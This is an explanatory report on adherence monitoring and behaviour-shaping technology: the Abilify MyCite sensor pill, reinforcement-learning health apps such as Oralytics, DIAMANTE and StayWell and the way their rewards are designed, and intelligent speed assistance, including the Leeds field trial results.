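Abilify MyCite was designed to remove most of the doubt that pillboxes leave about whether a patient swallowed her medication. It is a tablet of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, with a tiny sensor inside. According to Otsuka's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, a patch on the patient's torso detects the sensor after she swallows the tablet and sends the data to an app on her phone. Clinicians and carers can use a web portal. The app also tracks activity and mood, according to Citeline's *FDA Approves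 First Digital Pill*.

The United States rejected the tablet in 2016, then approved it in November 2017 for schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder and, together with antidepressants, major depression.

Ingestible sensors detect doses reasonably well. In the tuberculosis studies that Zary and colleagues reviewed, they detected at least 95% of the doses that staff watched patients take, although these were controlled tests. With Abilify MyCite, most tablets that are detected register within 30 minutes, but some take two hours and others never register. The manufacturer, Otsuka, therefore tells patients not to take a second tablet if the first doesn't register.

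It is much less clear whether the sensor helps patients. According to Otsuka's prescribing information, its ability to improve compliance or help adjust the dose "has not been established". One of the best arguments for the sensor concerns dosing. When a patient isn't improving, her psychiatrist can't easily tell whether the drug has failed or she hasn't been taking it. If he wrongly concludes that the drug has failed and raises the dose, she may have worse side effects if she then starts taking every tablet. A reliable record could prevent this, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

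The European Medicines Agency's *Abilify MyCite* describes two studies of how the system worked in selected, specially trained patients. The agency's provisional opinion was that it could not have authorised the product. In a separate document, the agency warned that patients might take too many doses if the system failed, and that the patch could irritate the skin. Otsuka's *Withdrawal of ABILIFY MYCITE (Aripiprazole)* (2020) records that the company withdrew its European application in July 2020.

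The product now appears to be off the American market too. PharmaCompass, a database of pharmaceutical products, lists the Abilify MyCite kit as discontinued. Otsuka's *A Trial in Adult Participants With Schizophrenia Treated Prospectively for 6‑months* was meant to compare how often patients went into psychiatric hospital before and after switching to the sensor pill, but its status is "Terminated/Withdrawn". Even if completed, the study would have been hard to interpret, because people often change treatment after a bad period and might have improved anyway.

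### Who the sensor informs

The case for monitoring psychiatric patients starts with the harm caused by missed medication. Nathan (2026), in *Digital Adherence Technologies Show Promise for Patients With Serious Mental Illness*, estimates that about half of people with psychiatric disorders don't fully adhere to their medication, which contributes to relapses and hospital stays. People who relapse can lose a job or a home. Some patients may themselves want a sensor, for instance to reassure a worried parent without arguing every night.

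The objections are also serious. Some people with schizophrenia have delusions that others are watching or controlling them, and this treatment involves swallowing a device that reports to a website. This could worsen the fear for some, or give them a good reason to refuse a drug that might have helped. Consent is another problem, as with other treatment in psychiatric wards, because a patient may think refusing the patch would delay her discharge.

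A reminder helps the patient with something she may have forgotten, but a sensor that detects whether she swallowed the tablet mostly informs other people, since she already knows. The sensor makes her more predictable to her clinician and family without helping her understand her own behaviour. This can still be useful to her, but only if she wants them to know.

The balance is different when the patient's memory is failing. UC Davis Health's *Clinical trial tests AI-assisted medication device for older adults with memory loss* (2026) describes research on a home device that helps people with cognitive impairment keep to their medication. Such a patient may not know whether she took her morning pills, and a record could keep her from taking them twice.

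Less intrusive tools exist for psychiatric patients as well. Nathan describes KisoLightApp, which sends people with schizophrenia spectrum disorders daily reminders and lets them record their doses, mood, sleep and stress. A patient who doesn't want to record a dose can leave the entry blank. In a two-week study, 17 of 19 participants used the app at least several times a week, but the study did not measure adherence, so the app isn't a proven alternative to more intrusive tools.

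A sensor pill could be acceptable for a patient who asked for it, chose who would see her data and could remove the patch without losing her treatment. Since the benefits remain unproven, a clinician has little justification for pressing a hesitant patient to use one.

### The right to stop

A patient who agrees to a treatment in January is not obliged to keep taking it in June. She lives with its effects and may learn things about them that neither she nor her doctor knew at the start.

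For example, Otsuka lists akathisia, a restlessness that can make it hard to sit still, among the common side effects of aripiprazole. The drug can also cause involuntary movements that may be permanent, and compulsive behaviour such as gambling. If a patient starts gambling compulsively, Otsuka advises her doctor to consider lowering the dose or stopping the drug.

Suppose a woman notices on a Friday that she has lost a month's rent at online poker, suspects her tablets are the cause and stops taking them. By her appointment the following Thursday, her record will have six missed doses, just as it would if she had gone away and forgotten her tablets. Stopping suddenly may have been unwise, and it would have been better to call her doctor first. But more reminders would be useless, because she had a good reason to stop and now needs to discuss the drug.

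The usual adherence score doesn't distinguish these cases because it divides the doses taken by the doses prescribed. Suppose another patient takes 18 of her first 20 daily doses, decides on day 21 that the side effects aren't worth it, and stops. After 30 days her score is 18/30, or 60%. A patient who wants the drug but forgets it on 12 scattered days also scores 60%. If adherence means taking a treatment as agreed with a clinician, the first patient's last ten days shouldn't count, because she had refused the drug and no longer accepted the plan. Her adherence over the 20 days before that was 18/20, or 90%.

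A learning program can make the mistake worse. In REINFORCE, if a patient had quietly decided to stop taking her tablets, the program would have received a reward of zero every day. It would then tend to try other messages, perhaps about the consequences of untreated diabetes or about her loved ones. These could help if she had forgotten, but if she had stopped because the tablets made her ill, the program would be trying to change her decision without any information about her reasons.

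The tuberculosis programmes had the same difficulty. Tadesse (2025), in *Engagement With Digital Adherence Technologies as Measures of Intervention Fidelity*, analysed nearly 1.4 million treatment days from 9,511 people in five countries. The software put each day into one of four categories:

- The patient opened the box or sent the code (84% of days).
- She did neither, but told staff later that she had taken the dose (11%).
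- She confirmed that she had not taken it (0.3%).
- Nobody knew (4%).

If a patient told staff that she had refused a dose, they could only mark it as missed because there was no category for refusal. Patients who didn't use the device received texts, then phone calls and home visits. In a South African trial described in *The effect of smart pillboxes on TB stigma among adults*, staff also chose between a text, a call and a visit based on how often the box had stayed shut. A home visit may help someone who is too ill to get up, but it could also reveal her diagnosis to the neighbours.

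In the Chinese trial, patients who missed more than half of their doses in a month were supposed to switch to direct observation, whatever their reason. The researchers grouped patients who refused treatment altogether with those the clinic had lost contact with. This grouping makes sense for measuring how many people complete treatment, but it hides how many decided against it.

The right to stop taking medication has limits. A person with psychosis may refuse a drug because of the illness, for instance if she believes her doctor is poisoning her. Nathan lists lack of insight as one reason for non-adherence, alongside side effects, stigma and the cost and complexity of treatment. A sensor records the same missed dose in all these cases, and only someone who talks to the patient can judge whether she understands the decision. If she doesn't, and the law allows treatment without consent, she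 should have the protection of a formal procedure, which a program that sends her increasingly insistent messages does not provide.

Tuberculosis also puts other people at risk, which may justify asking an infectious patient to stay away from others and, in some cases, taking stronger measures. But that risk is not a reason to record her refusal to take medication as forgetfulness, because staff who misunderstand why she stopped are less likely to persuade her to start again.

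### Recording a refusal

A medication app could fix much of this with a button that means "I've decided not to take this". The app would then stop sending persuasive messages about that drug, let the patient give a reason, and ask whether she wants her clinician to call. It could also warn her if stopping suddenly is dangerous. Because people sometimes make such decisions on a bad day, it could ask once, about a week later, whether she still feels the same way.

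Her record would then separate how regularly she took the drug while she wanted it from when and why she stopped. Clinics would need to report both. If they left out refusals, a clinic with poor results could improve its average by recording patients who forgot as having refused. If they reported only the overall score, staff would have a reason to talk patients out of using the button.

Some patients would rather not take their pills than tell a doctor that they disagree, so a patient who misses several doses in a row without explanation should be asked an open question about how the treatment is going before anyone assumes they forgot. The question has to come soon. Tadesse found that 9% of pillbox users and 18% of label users had a gap of more than seven consecutive days in their digital records that staff either took over a week to follow up or never followed up.

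Some evidence suggests that digital tools can help patients report problems. In the randomised trials that Mohamed and colleagues reviewed, the odds of a reported side effect were 1.57 times as high among people using the technologies. Some of them may have had more side effects because they took more pills. But if part of the increase came from easier contact with staff, that part is a benefit, because a patient who mentions her nausea in the second week may get a different drug before she gives up treatment.

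## Digital therapeutics that learn when to prompt

The program in REINFORCE was rewarded when patients took their doses, with no penalty for sending texts. A message that annoyed a patient lowered the reward only if she then missed a pill. Oralytics is a just-in-time adaptive intervention, a toothbrushing app for people at risk of dental disease. Its reward includes a penalty for prompting too much, and its designers have published the formula, so anyone can work out what the program is rewarded for.

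A digital therapeutic is software offered as a treatment for a disease or disorder, with clinical evidence that it works. For the app Oralytics, that evidence is still being gathered. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang et al., 2024) describes its first full trial, which enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. Each patient received an electric toothbrush with sensors and used the app for 70 days. A reinforcement-learning program decided whether to send each patient a prompt twice a day, or 140 times per patient.

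### One decision

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes what happens when the program has to decide in the evening whether to prompt a patient who has been brushing their teeth badly.

The program first puts together the patient's state from four facts: whether it is morning or evening, how well she has brushed over the past week, how many prompts she has had in that time, and whether she opened the app the day before.

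The program uses these four facts to estimate the advantage of a prompt, which is the expected reward with a prompt minus the expected reward without one. The estimate is a weighted sum of the facts plus a constant. The weights are uncertain, so the program works with a range of plausible values. The more of that range favours a prompt, the more likely the program is to send one. If the probability is 0.7, it sends a prompt in about seven out of ten such cases, chosen at random. The method is a variant of Thompson sampling. The designers keep the probability away from 0 and 1 so that the program keeps trying both options and researchers can later compare what followed each.

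The program learns when to send a prompt, but other software picks the content at random. The prompt may tell the patient that she has won a gift for herself or her favourite charity, ask her a question, or comment on her brushing.

The toothbrush then measures her brushing quality, Q, which is the number of seconds she brushes minus the seconds she presses too hard, up to a maximum of 180. Q is 100 if she brushes for 110 seconds and presses too hard for 10 of them, and 0 if she goes to bed without brushing. The cap means the program gains nothing by getting people to brush for five minutes.

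On Sunday mornings the program updates its weights using all the data collected so far from every participant, so what this patient did on Tuesday evening can affect the prompts other patients get the following week.

### What a prompt costs

The reward for each decision is not simply Q. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, define it as

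R = Q − C

The cost C is zero if the program sends no prompt. If it sends one, the cost is

C = ξ₁ · 1(B > 111 and A > 0.5) + ξ₂ · 1(A > 0.8)

Here B is the patient's average brushing quality over the last 14 decisions, and A is the share of those decisions at which she got a prompt. Both averages give more weight to recent decisions, with the latest counting for 11% and the one a week ago for 4%. Each expression 1(…) equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The designers planned to set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100, but left room to revise this before the trial. With those values, the formula deducts 100 seconds of brushing for a prompt if the patient already brushes well and has had prompts more than half the time. It also deducts 100 seconds for any patient who has had prompts more than 80% of the time, so the total for a good brusher above that level is 200.

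The Oralytics designers assumed that a prompt never makes the next brushing session worse, but that too many prompts make later prompts less effective. The program's choices are based only on the reward that follows each decision, so the designers added by hand a penalty for this one delayed effect. A program that planned ahead could learn the effect from data, but it would have to learn far more from 140 noisy decisions per person. Planning ahead also gives a system like a click-driven feed an incentive to change its users for later gain.

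The designers chose the weights by simulating patients from the brushing records of 13 people. In every version they tried, the program with no penalty for prompting did worst, even when judged only by how well the simulated patients brushed. However, these patients were set to tire of prompts at exactly the thresholds used in the penalty formula, and the 13 real people had never received any prompts. The simulation therefore shows that the penalty works if people tire as the designers assumed, but that assumption still has to be checked against the trial data.

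### Three rewards and two patients

An invented example shows how much depends on the reward. One patient brushes well, has recently averaged 115 seconds, and was prompted at 60% of recent decisions. Tonight she will brush for 116 seconds without a prompt and 120 with one. A prompt also raises her chance of opening the app from 5% to 40%. The other patient averages 28 seconds and was prompted at 20% of decisions. She will brush for 30 seconds without a prompt and 50 with one, and a prompt raises her chance of opening the app from 2% to 10%.

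| Reward | Gain from prompting the good brusher | Gain from prompting the poor brusher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for opening the app | +0.35 | +0.08 |
| Brushing quality alone | +4 seconds | +20 seconds |
| Brushing quality minus the cost | −96 seconds | +20 seconds |

A program rewarded for app use would prompt both patients. If it could send only one prompt, it would send it to the woman who already brushes well and hardly needs it. A program rewarded only for brushing quality would put the other patient first, but it would still interrupt the good brusher every evening to gain four seconds of brushing. It would stop prompting her only if its reward also penalised each prompt.

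In practice the limits are less sharp than in the formula. Because the program's estimate is a weighted sum, it cannot reproduce a sudden jump at 50% or 80%, so the program learns only roughly where the penalty begins. The real program sent prompts at about a third of decisions, well below either threshold.

The formula protects patients from nagging but does little to prevent dependence on prompts. Suppose a patient brushes for 120 seconds whenever she is prompted and not at all otherwise. If she is prompted half the time, she averages about 60 seconds, so the formula classes her as a poor brusher and applies no penalty until she is prompted more than 80% of the time. The program would keep prompting her for as long as she had the app, because each prompt leads to 120 seconds of brushing. If she learned to brush after her evening tea instead, the program's reward would be at least as high,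 but it can't steer her towards that habit because it controls only the prompts.

A designer who wanted a lasting routine could give each patient some randomly chosen weeks without prompts and reward the program for how well the patient brushed in those weeks. The weeks would have to be random because a program that picked them itself could pick the easy ones. The program would learn slowly, though, because it would get a few scores per patient instead of 140.

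### What the first trial found

The program seems to have learned something about when prompts help. Trella and colleagues compared what it learned from the real patients with what it learned in 500 simulated trials where prompts made no difference. It came to favour evening prompts for people who had recently averaged about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It learned to prompt less in the morning for people who had averaged about 100 seconds, had received prompts 45% of the time and had opened the app. Both patterns were stronger than chance would explain. Another pattern, in which the program also seemed to have learned that prompts helped, was probably due to chance.

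This is roughly how one would want a health app to behave. But the program learned from a reward that subtracted a penalty for sending prompts, so it may have sent good brushers fewer prompts partly because of the penalty and not because prompts failed to improve their brushing.

The main question is whether people brushed better after a prompt than they would have without one. Trella and colleagues left it to a separate analysis, which does not yet appear to have been published. A larger trial is under way, and Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists 230 planned participants and a completion date of September 2027. According to the trial listings at MedPath and Veeva, the primary outcome covers only the 19 weeks of coaching. Even a clear success would therefore not show how people brush after the coaching ends.

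### Prompts that arrive too late

Patients in the first trial gave their usual brushing times when they enrolled, and the app scheduled its prompts around those times throughout. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, compared the stated times with the toothbrush records of 69 participants. In 47.6% of the 1,808 half-days with both a prompt and brushing, the participant had brushed before the prompt arrived. The paper says the app sent prompts at the stated times, whereas the earlier Oralytics papers say it sent them an hour before. Either way, those prompts came too late to affect the brushing they were meant to improve.

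In a rough comparison from the same figures, people brushed in about 54% of the half-days with a prompt and 57% of those without. The program was supposed to send more prompts to people who were brushing badly, so the lower figure does not mean that prompts put people off. The trial needs its proper analysis to account for this.

Gullapalli and colleagues' remedy is to predict when each person will brush. A regression model, updated as new data come in, gives an expected time μ and a measure of its own uncertainty σ. The app then schedules the prompt at

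I = μ − ασ

where α sets how cautious to be. If the model expects someone to brush at 8.00, give or take half an hour, and α is 1, the prompt goes out at 7.30. If her mornings vary by two hours, it goes out at 6.00.

The measure of success was coverage, the share of brushing sessions that took place within a set number of hours after the scheduled time. With a three-hour limit, coverage rose from 42.5% with the patients' own stated times to 52.4% with the adaptive method. Among the first 20 people to finish the new trial, it rose from 48.8% to 58.8%. Nobody has yet shown that patients brush better as a result.

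The method works best for people who are already fairly predictable. One participant brushed at such varied times that the adaptive schedule did worse than the times they had given at the start. Software that relies on forecasting people's behaviour is least useful to those with chaotic days, who may need the most help.

Rewarding coverage would also be risky, because a schedule can score well when people wait for their phones to tell them to brush. In one simulation, people always brushed within the allowed hours after a prompt. With a five-hour limit, coverage reached 78%, compared with about 65% when prompts had only the influence estimated from the trial data.

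### Growing used to prompts

The Oralytics penalty for prompting uses the same thresholds for everyone, but people probably differ in how quickly they tire of prompts and how quickly they recover. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) gives each person a separate state for each kind of message, which changes over time. Sending a message can make it less effective, which the paper calls habituation, and a pause can restore its effect. The program estimates these states as it runs and uses the estimates to choose messages.

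In an invented example, a prompt initially adds 20 seconds of brushing. Each prompt cuts the effect of the next by a fifth, and each day without one restores a quarter of the lost effect. With daily prompts, the gains shrink from 20 seconds to 16, then 12.8, and so on towards zero, adding up to about 100 seconds over 70 days. With a prompt every other day, the effect settles at 12.5 seconds per prompt and the total is about 456 seconds, more than four times as much from half as many prompts. A program designed only to increase tonight's brushing can therefore reduce the total gain by prompting too often.

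Li and colleagues tested their method on data from two trials, one on physical activity and one on the treatment of bipolar disorder. Its choices came closer to the best possible ones than those of existing methods. They also proved that its total shortfall from the best possible choices grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T decisions. The limit on the average shortfall per decision therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4). Halving that limit takes 16 times as many decisions, so the guarantee is weak for a patient with 140 decisions.

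A prompt can also stop having an effect because the habit has formed. Someone who now brushes after her evening tea will brush equally well with or without a prompt, so its measured effect falls to zero, just as it does for someone who has learned to ignore her phone. The program has to check how well each person brushes to tell the two cases apart. It should stop prompting someone who brushes well without prompts, while a pause or a different kind of help might work for someone who hardly brushes at all. A program that treats both cases as habituation would resume its prompts after a pause, which would be a nuisance to the person who already has the habit.

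### When the app can't measure the behaviour

*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure. The phone detects when a participant arrives at a restaurant or grocery shop, and software decides whether to send a notification. For some participants, a learning program takes over that decision after two months. A toothbrush can record brushing, but no cheap sensor detects whether someone has chosen a low-salt meal, so the program's reward is based on app use instead. The reward is 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 if she doesn't.

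Early on, opening the app is a reasonable proxy for eating less salt, since someone new to the diet may well look up low-salt dishes there. Later, app use can fall as the diet improves. Suppose a woman opens the app on eight of her first ten restaurant visits and orders a low-salt meal on five. Six months later she knows the menus, so in ten visits she opens the app once and orders a low-salt meal nine times, and the system's reward falls from 8 to 1.

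Gonzalez and colleagues expected that the program might send too few messages late in the trial, and accepted that because people tire of messages anyway. The mistake is fairly harmless in their design, because the program can only send a notification or stay silent, and staying silent is fine for someone who no longer needs help. The same reward would be more worrying in a program that could also write its own messages. It might learn that warning a user about strokes gets her to open the app again, and the reward would give it no reason to stop even if her diet was already good.

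According to *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, the second version of HeartSteps, a walking app, learned to raise people's step counts in the 30 minutes after a suggestion. The third version will aim instead to improve how people feel about physical activity, because recent research links those feelings more closely to keeping it up. It will pair suggestions to walk with something pleasant.

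Rewarding the app when users come to enjoy walking is presumably closer to what most of them want, since a person who enjoys walking no longer needs the app. But someone who agreed to receive walking suggestions has not obviously agreed to let software try to change her feelings, so the app should tell her about this aim before she starts.

### DIAMANTE

Two finished trials compared messages chosen by a learning program with messages chosen at random. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports on DIAMANTE, which followed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. All had a step-counting app. One group also received daily texts that a program picked to increase the next day's steps, another received daily texts picked at random, and a control group received only a weekly question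 about mood.

The fitted trend for the adaptive group rose by 606 daily steps, or 19%, over the 24 weeks, compared with 59 steps for the group sent random texts and 136 for the control group. These differences were statistically significant, and DIAMANTE is among the better evidence that a learning program can change behaviour.

The groups ended up much closer together than those figures suggest. The adaptive group started lowest, at an estimated 3,197 steps, against 3,698 for the random-text group and 3,480 for the control group. Adding each group's gain gives final counts of about 3,800, 3,760 and 3,620 steps, respectively. The adaptive group may have been catching up, as groups that start low tend to do by chance alone. The statistical model gave each person her own starting level but not her own trend, which can make differences between trends look more certain than they are.

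The program also sent more messages. It skipped the motivational text on 9% of occasions, compared with 24% in the random group, and the feedback on 6%, compared with 20%. It was rewarded only for steps and not penalized for sending messages, so it would be expected to send more if extra texts seemed to help even a little. But the number of messages can't fully explain its results, because people who got random texts did no better than those who got almost none.

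### StayWell

The StayWell study was much larger. *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 1,121 adults who received daily texts for 60 days. Everyone was asked each day to rate their mood from 1 to 9. For one group, a program designed to achieve high mood ratings chose which kind of mental health tip to send and when. A second group got tips at random, and a control group got none.

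Depression scores fell by 25% overall and anxiety scores by 24%. Depression scores fell by 27% in the group that received adaptive messages, 23% in the group that received random tips and 24% in the control group, but the differences were not statistically significant. Anxiety scores fell by 28%, 21% and 22% respectively, and those differences narrowly missed significance. The control group answered the largest share of mood requests, 81% compared with 74% in the adaptive group.

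Every group improved by a similar amount, so the tips may have added little. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that rating one's mood each day may itself be a treatment. That is possible, but people often sign up for such a trial when they feel unusually bad and then recover anyway, and this trial can't rule that out because every group rated their mood. The adaptive messages did beat random ones among people with mild depression or none, but the researchers found this only by dividing up the sample after the main result disappointed them, so the finding needs to be tested in another trial.

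The program could also increase its reward without improving anyone's mood, because it chose when to send the tip and the mood request arrived three hours later. If someone usually feels better in the evening, for example, the program could raise her ratings by sending the tip in the afternoon. The paper doesn't report whether this happened. Asking for the rating at a fixed time would have prevented it.

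### Does every patient need her own model?

These trials provide little evidence for the argument companies often use to justify collecting detailed personal data, which is that good support requires a close model of each user. StayWell's program learned about each person only from her own replies. It could send one of six kinds of tip or none, at one of three times of day, so in 60 days it could try each combination only about three times. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues think a model shared between participants might have done better.

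Oralytics used one model for all participants, and Trella and colleagues later tested that choice in a simulation based on the trial data. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with the shared model and 69.4 seconds with a separate model for each person. The difference is too small to matter for dental health, but it means that individual models brought no benefit within 70 days.

In Gullapalli and colleagues' work on timing, by contrast, individual models predicted brushing times better than people's own statements did, probably because brushing time is simple and the toothbrush records it almost every day. How a person responds to one kind of message under particular conditions is much harder to learn from a few noisy examples.

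An app may have good reason to learn when its user brushes her teeth, but it has less reason to build a detailed profile of what persuades her. A model shared across users still needs data from everyone, but each person's record can be shorter and less revealing, which leaves the company with less to misuse if it later decides to sell them something.

### A disorder treated with regularity

In all these examples regularity serves some other goal, such as healthy gums, but in social rhythm therapy it is much closer to being the treatment itself. The therapy is for bipolar disorder, in which people have episodes of mania and depression. It is based on the theory that disrupted routines disturb the body clock and can set off an episode. Patients write down when they get up, first have contact with another person, start work, eat dinner and go to bed. A therapist helps them keep these times steady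 and plan for disruptions such as a night flight. The standard treatment also includes work on personal relationships.

The psychologist Ellen Frank and colleagues published the best-known trial of social rhythm therapy in 2005. It included 175 acutely ill patients, all of whom were offered medication. The therapy did not help them recover faster than the comparison treatment, which was regular clinical support and education about the illness. But patients who had social rhythm therapy during the acute phase then went longer without a new episode over two years of follow-up. This held whichever treatment they had during those two years, so the benefit seems to have outlasted the therapy. Patients whose routines became more regular were also less likely to relapse, although people who are recovering well may find it easier to keep regular hours.

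Researchers at Cornell University worked with Frank on a digital version called MoodRhythm, which tracks daily routines on a phone. In a related study, seven patients carried phones for four weeks, and the sensor data distinguished their stable periods from their unstable ones fairly well. The study was very small and did not test whether the app prevents episodes.

A learning version shouldn't be rewarded for regularity alone, because someone who is severely depressed and stays in bed all day has a very regular routine. The reward would also have to include whether she was active and how she felt. The program would also have to tolerate some irregularity, because a patient with a new baby or a night shift can't keep steady hours, and prompts about her bedtime would mostly remind her of that.

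### What regulators ask

In the United States, software that treats a disease generally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs its benefits against its risks. FDA guidance on new kinds of device lists how long the benefit lasts as one factor to consider. The agency also lets makers of AI-based devices set out planned changes in advance, which matters for a program that keeps updating itself. In Germany, health insurers pay for apps on an official list. A manufacturer must show that its app improves patients' health or care to get a permanent listing, but can get a provisional one while it collects the evidence.

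Neither system has a general rule that trials must continue after people stop using the product. An app could therefore win approval with results measured only while the coaching is running, like those the new Oralytics trial will produce. If the app is sold as a way to build a habit, those results would not test its main claim.

The missing evidence on what happens after prompts stop would often be easy to collect. In a 19-week toothbrushing trial, researchers could switch off the prompts after week 15 for a random half of the users and let the toothbrushes keep recording. Deliberately withdrawing prompts would be much harder to defend in bipolar disorder, where a lapse could mean a manic episode. A regulator could instead ask the company to follow patients who stop using the app on their own and report how many relapse.

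## Driving assistance and duties to other people

A woman who brushes her teeth badly harms mostly herself, so an app that keeps prompting her needs her approval. If she drives past a school at 45 mph, she endangers children who never agreed to the risk. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, reports almost 20,000 deaths and around 100,000 serious injuries on EU roads each year (ETSC, 2026). Speeding plays a part in many of them. *ISA in the USA* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports that speeding was a factor in 29% of US road deaths in 2021. Among the cases discussed earlier in this report, only tuberculosis involved irregular behaviour that seriously endangered others. Such danger is normal on the road, and it may justify making a driver more predictable without her approval.

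### What a driver owes other people

People on the road constantly predict what others will do. A man about to cross a 30 mph street sees a car 33 metres away and assumes it is going at about the usual speed. From the kerb, he probably can't tell 30 mph from 35 mph. If he steps out, the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second. She stops just short of him if she was driving at 30 mph, but at 35 mph she hits him at about 24 mph.

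The argument for influencing her without her approval goes like this:

- A driver puts other people at risk, and they have not agreed to it and often cannot avoid it.
- She owes it to them to keep that risk within publicly agreed bounds, and to drive in a way they can anticipate.
- The speed limit is one of those bounds.
- A system that only holds her to the limit takes away nothing she was entitled to.
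- Such a system can therefore be legitimate even if she has not endorsed it.

This is close to John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use power over an adult against her will only to prevent harm to others. It also explains why a speed limiter need not be a form of capture. The driver may dislike the pattern and be unable to leave it, but it mainly serves the people around her, not the company that made the car.

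One objection is that speed limits are crude, since the same 30 mph applies at noon and on an empty street at three in the morning. A driver may sometimes exceed the limit without endangering anyone. But a pedestrian at the kerb can't check the driver's judgement, and some drivers who trust their own judgement are dangerous.

A better objection is that a person's duty doesn't entitle others to enforce it by machine. People ought to keep their promises, but hardly anyone would want a phone that made them do so. Enforcement also has drawbacks, which depend on how forceful it is and how often it goes wrong. And the duty covers only what affects other people's safety, such as speed, lane-keeping and attention. It doesn't entitle anyone to a say in a driver's choice of route or to a record of where she has been.

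### Warnings, resistance and hard limits

Intelligent speed assistance is a car system that gets the speed limit from a camera or a digital map and warns the driver or holds the car back. The weakest version only gives a warning, such as a beep. A stronger version pushes the accelerator pedal back against the driver's foot or cuts engine power at the limit, but the driver can override it. The strongest is a hard limit with no override.

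A warning seems to need the least justification, and American drivers say they prefer it. Reagan and Cicchino asked 1,802 drivers to each rate a description of one system. Over 60% of those who rated a warning found it acceptable, compared with about half for a pedal that pushes back or a limiter the driver can override. The gap shrank once the researchers controlled for other differences between respondents.

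People who had tried the systems felt differently. ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Interface Study* (2020) describes an experiment in which 30 people tried five versions in a driving simulator. They rated beeps and a vibrating pedal as the most annoying and overridable speed control as the most pleasant. Beeps were worse with a passenger, probably because the passenger could hear that the driver was speeding. These drivers mostly kept to the limits anyway, so the experiment could not establish which version reduces speeding most. It does suggest that a more forceful system can be less unpleasant, and that drivers are more likely to switch off beeps than speed control.

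A hard speed limit is more difficult to defend. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) describes a simulator test of such a limit on rural roads. Drivers overtook less often and abandoned more of their attempts. When they overtook, they cut back in more sharply and closer to the car they had passed. The researchers attribute this to drivers' habit of speeding to get past, and think drivers may learn to overtake within the limit. But people in oncoming cars would bear part of the risk while drivers learned, and drivers have duties to them too.

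The system may also have the wrong speed limit. Suppose a car is right about the limit on 98% of the 12,000 km it covers in a year. On the other 240 km, a false warning would be a nuisance, and the driver could push through any mistaken resistance from the accelerator. But a hard limiter that mistook a motorway for a 30 mph street would hold the car at 30 mph in front of faster lorries. According to Euro NCAP's *On-road driving*, the crash-testing organisation now drives each model over 2,000 km to check the accuracy of its speed-limit information, having previously used a 100 km route.

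For ordinary drivers, the duty to others supports a system whose resistance they can override in an emergency. The main British trial tested a system of this kind.

### The British speed trial

Lai and colleagues fitted 20 Skoda estate cars with speed assistance and lent them in turn to private motorists and to employees who drove for work, in and around Leeds and in Leicestershire. Each person drove for 28 days without the system, 112 days with it, and then 28 more days without it. The analysis covers 79 drivers and 570,660 km, including 352,109 km in the middle phase.

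When a car's speed came within 10% of the speed limit, the system capped engine power at the level needed to hold the limit, unless the driver asked for less. It braked if the car went more than 2% over. If the driver pressed the accelerator much too hard, the pedal vibrated. The driver could override the system by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing the accelerator to the floor, and the system resumed control once the car's speed fell below the limit.

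The table gives the percentage of distance that people drove above the limit.

| Speed limit | First month, without the system | Four months with it | Last month, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43.2 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| 30 mph | 39.5 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| 40 mph | 28.4 | 23.9 | 28.5 |
| 50 mph | 27.8 | 24.1 | 28.7 |
| 60 mph | 6.8 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| 70 mph | 31.3 | 24.5 | 33.0 |

Speeding fell significantly on 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph roads while the system was on, then rose again when it was turned off. Speeding in the last month did not differ significantly from the first month on any type of road. The trial had no comparison group, but few other explanations would fit changes that coincided with turning the system on and off.

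The falls in speeding look small partly because the figures count any speed above the limit, and the system let cars drift slightly over it on flat or downhill roads. The figures also include the distance people drove after overriding the system. The system had more effect on the fastest driving. On 70 mph roads, the 85th percentile speed (the speed that 85% of measurements were at or below) fell from 78.0 mph to 73.7 mph, then rose to 76.9 mph.

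Lai and colleagues also found that drivers kept a steadier speed with the system. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of speed divided by the average speed) was lower on every type of road, particularly in 20 and 30 mph zones, where pedestrians most need to judge how fast a car is coming. Sudden hard braking was rarer too, at about 6 events per 100,000 km with the system and 10 without, but there were only 43 events in total, so the difference could be chance.

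Drivers overrode the system for 16% of the distance on 70 mph roads, 13% on 20 mph roads and 8% on 30 mph roads. They overrode it more often as they gained experience with it. Men, younger drivers and people who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode it more than others did. Men and younger drivers also sped more, so the researchers concluded that the drivers who most needed the system used it least.

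### Compliance without habit

The questionnaire results were more encouraging than the cars' logs. Drivers reported a weaker intention to speed at the end of the trial than at the start. They also reported fewer errors, lapses and violations while the system was on, and fewer still a month after it was turned off.

Several explanations could reconcile this with the logs. Intention predicts speeding only weakly, and in this trial it explained just 11% of the differences between drivers. The questionnaire on violations also covers more than speeding, so people may have improved in other ways. Or they may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Whichever explanation is right, a study that relied on questionnaires would have reported a lasting success.

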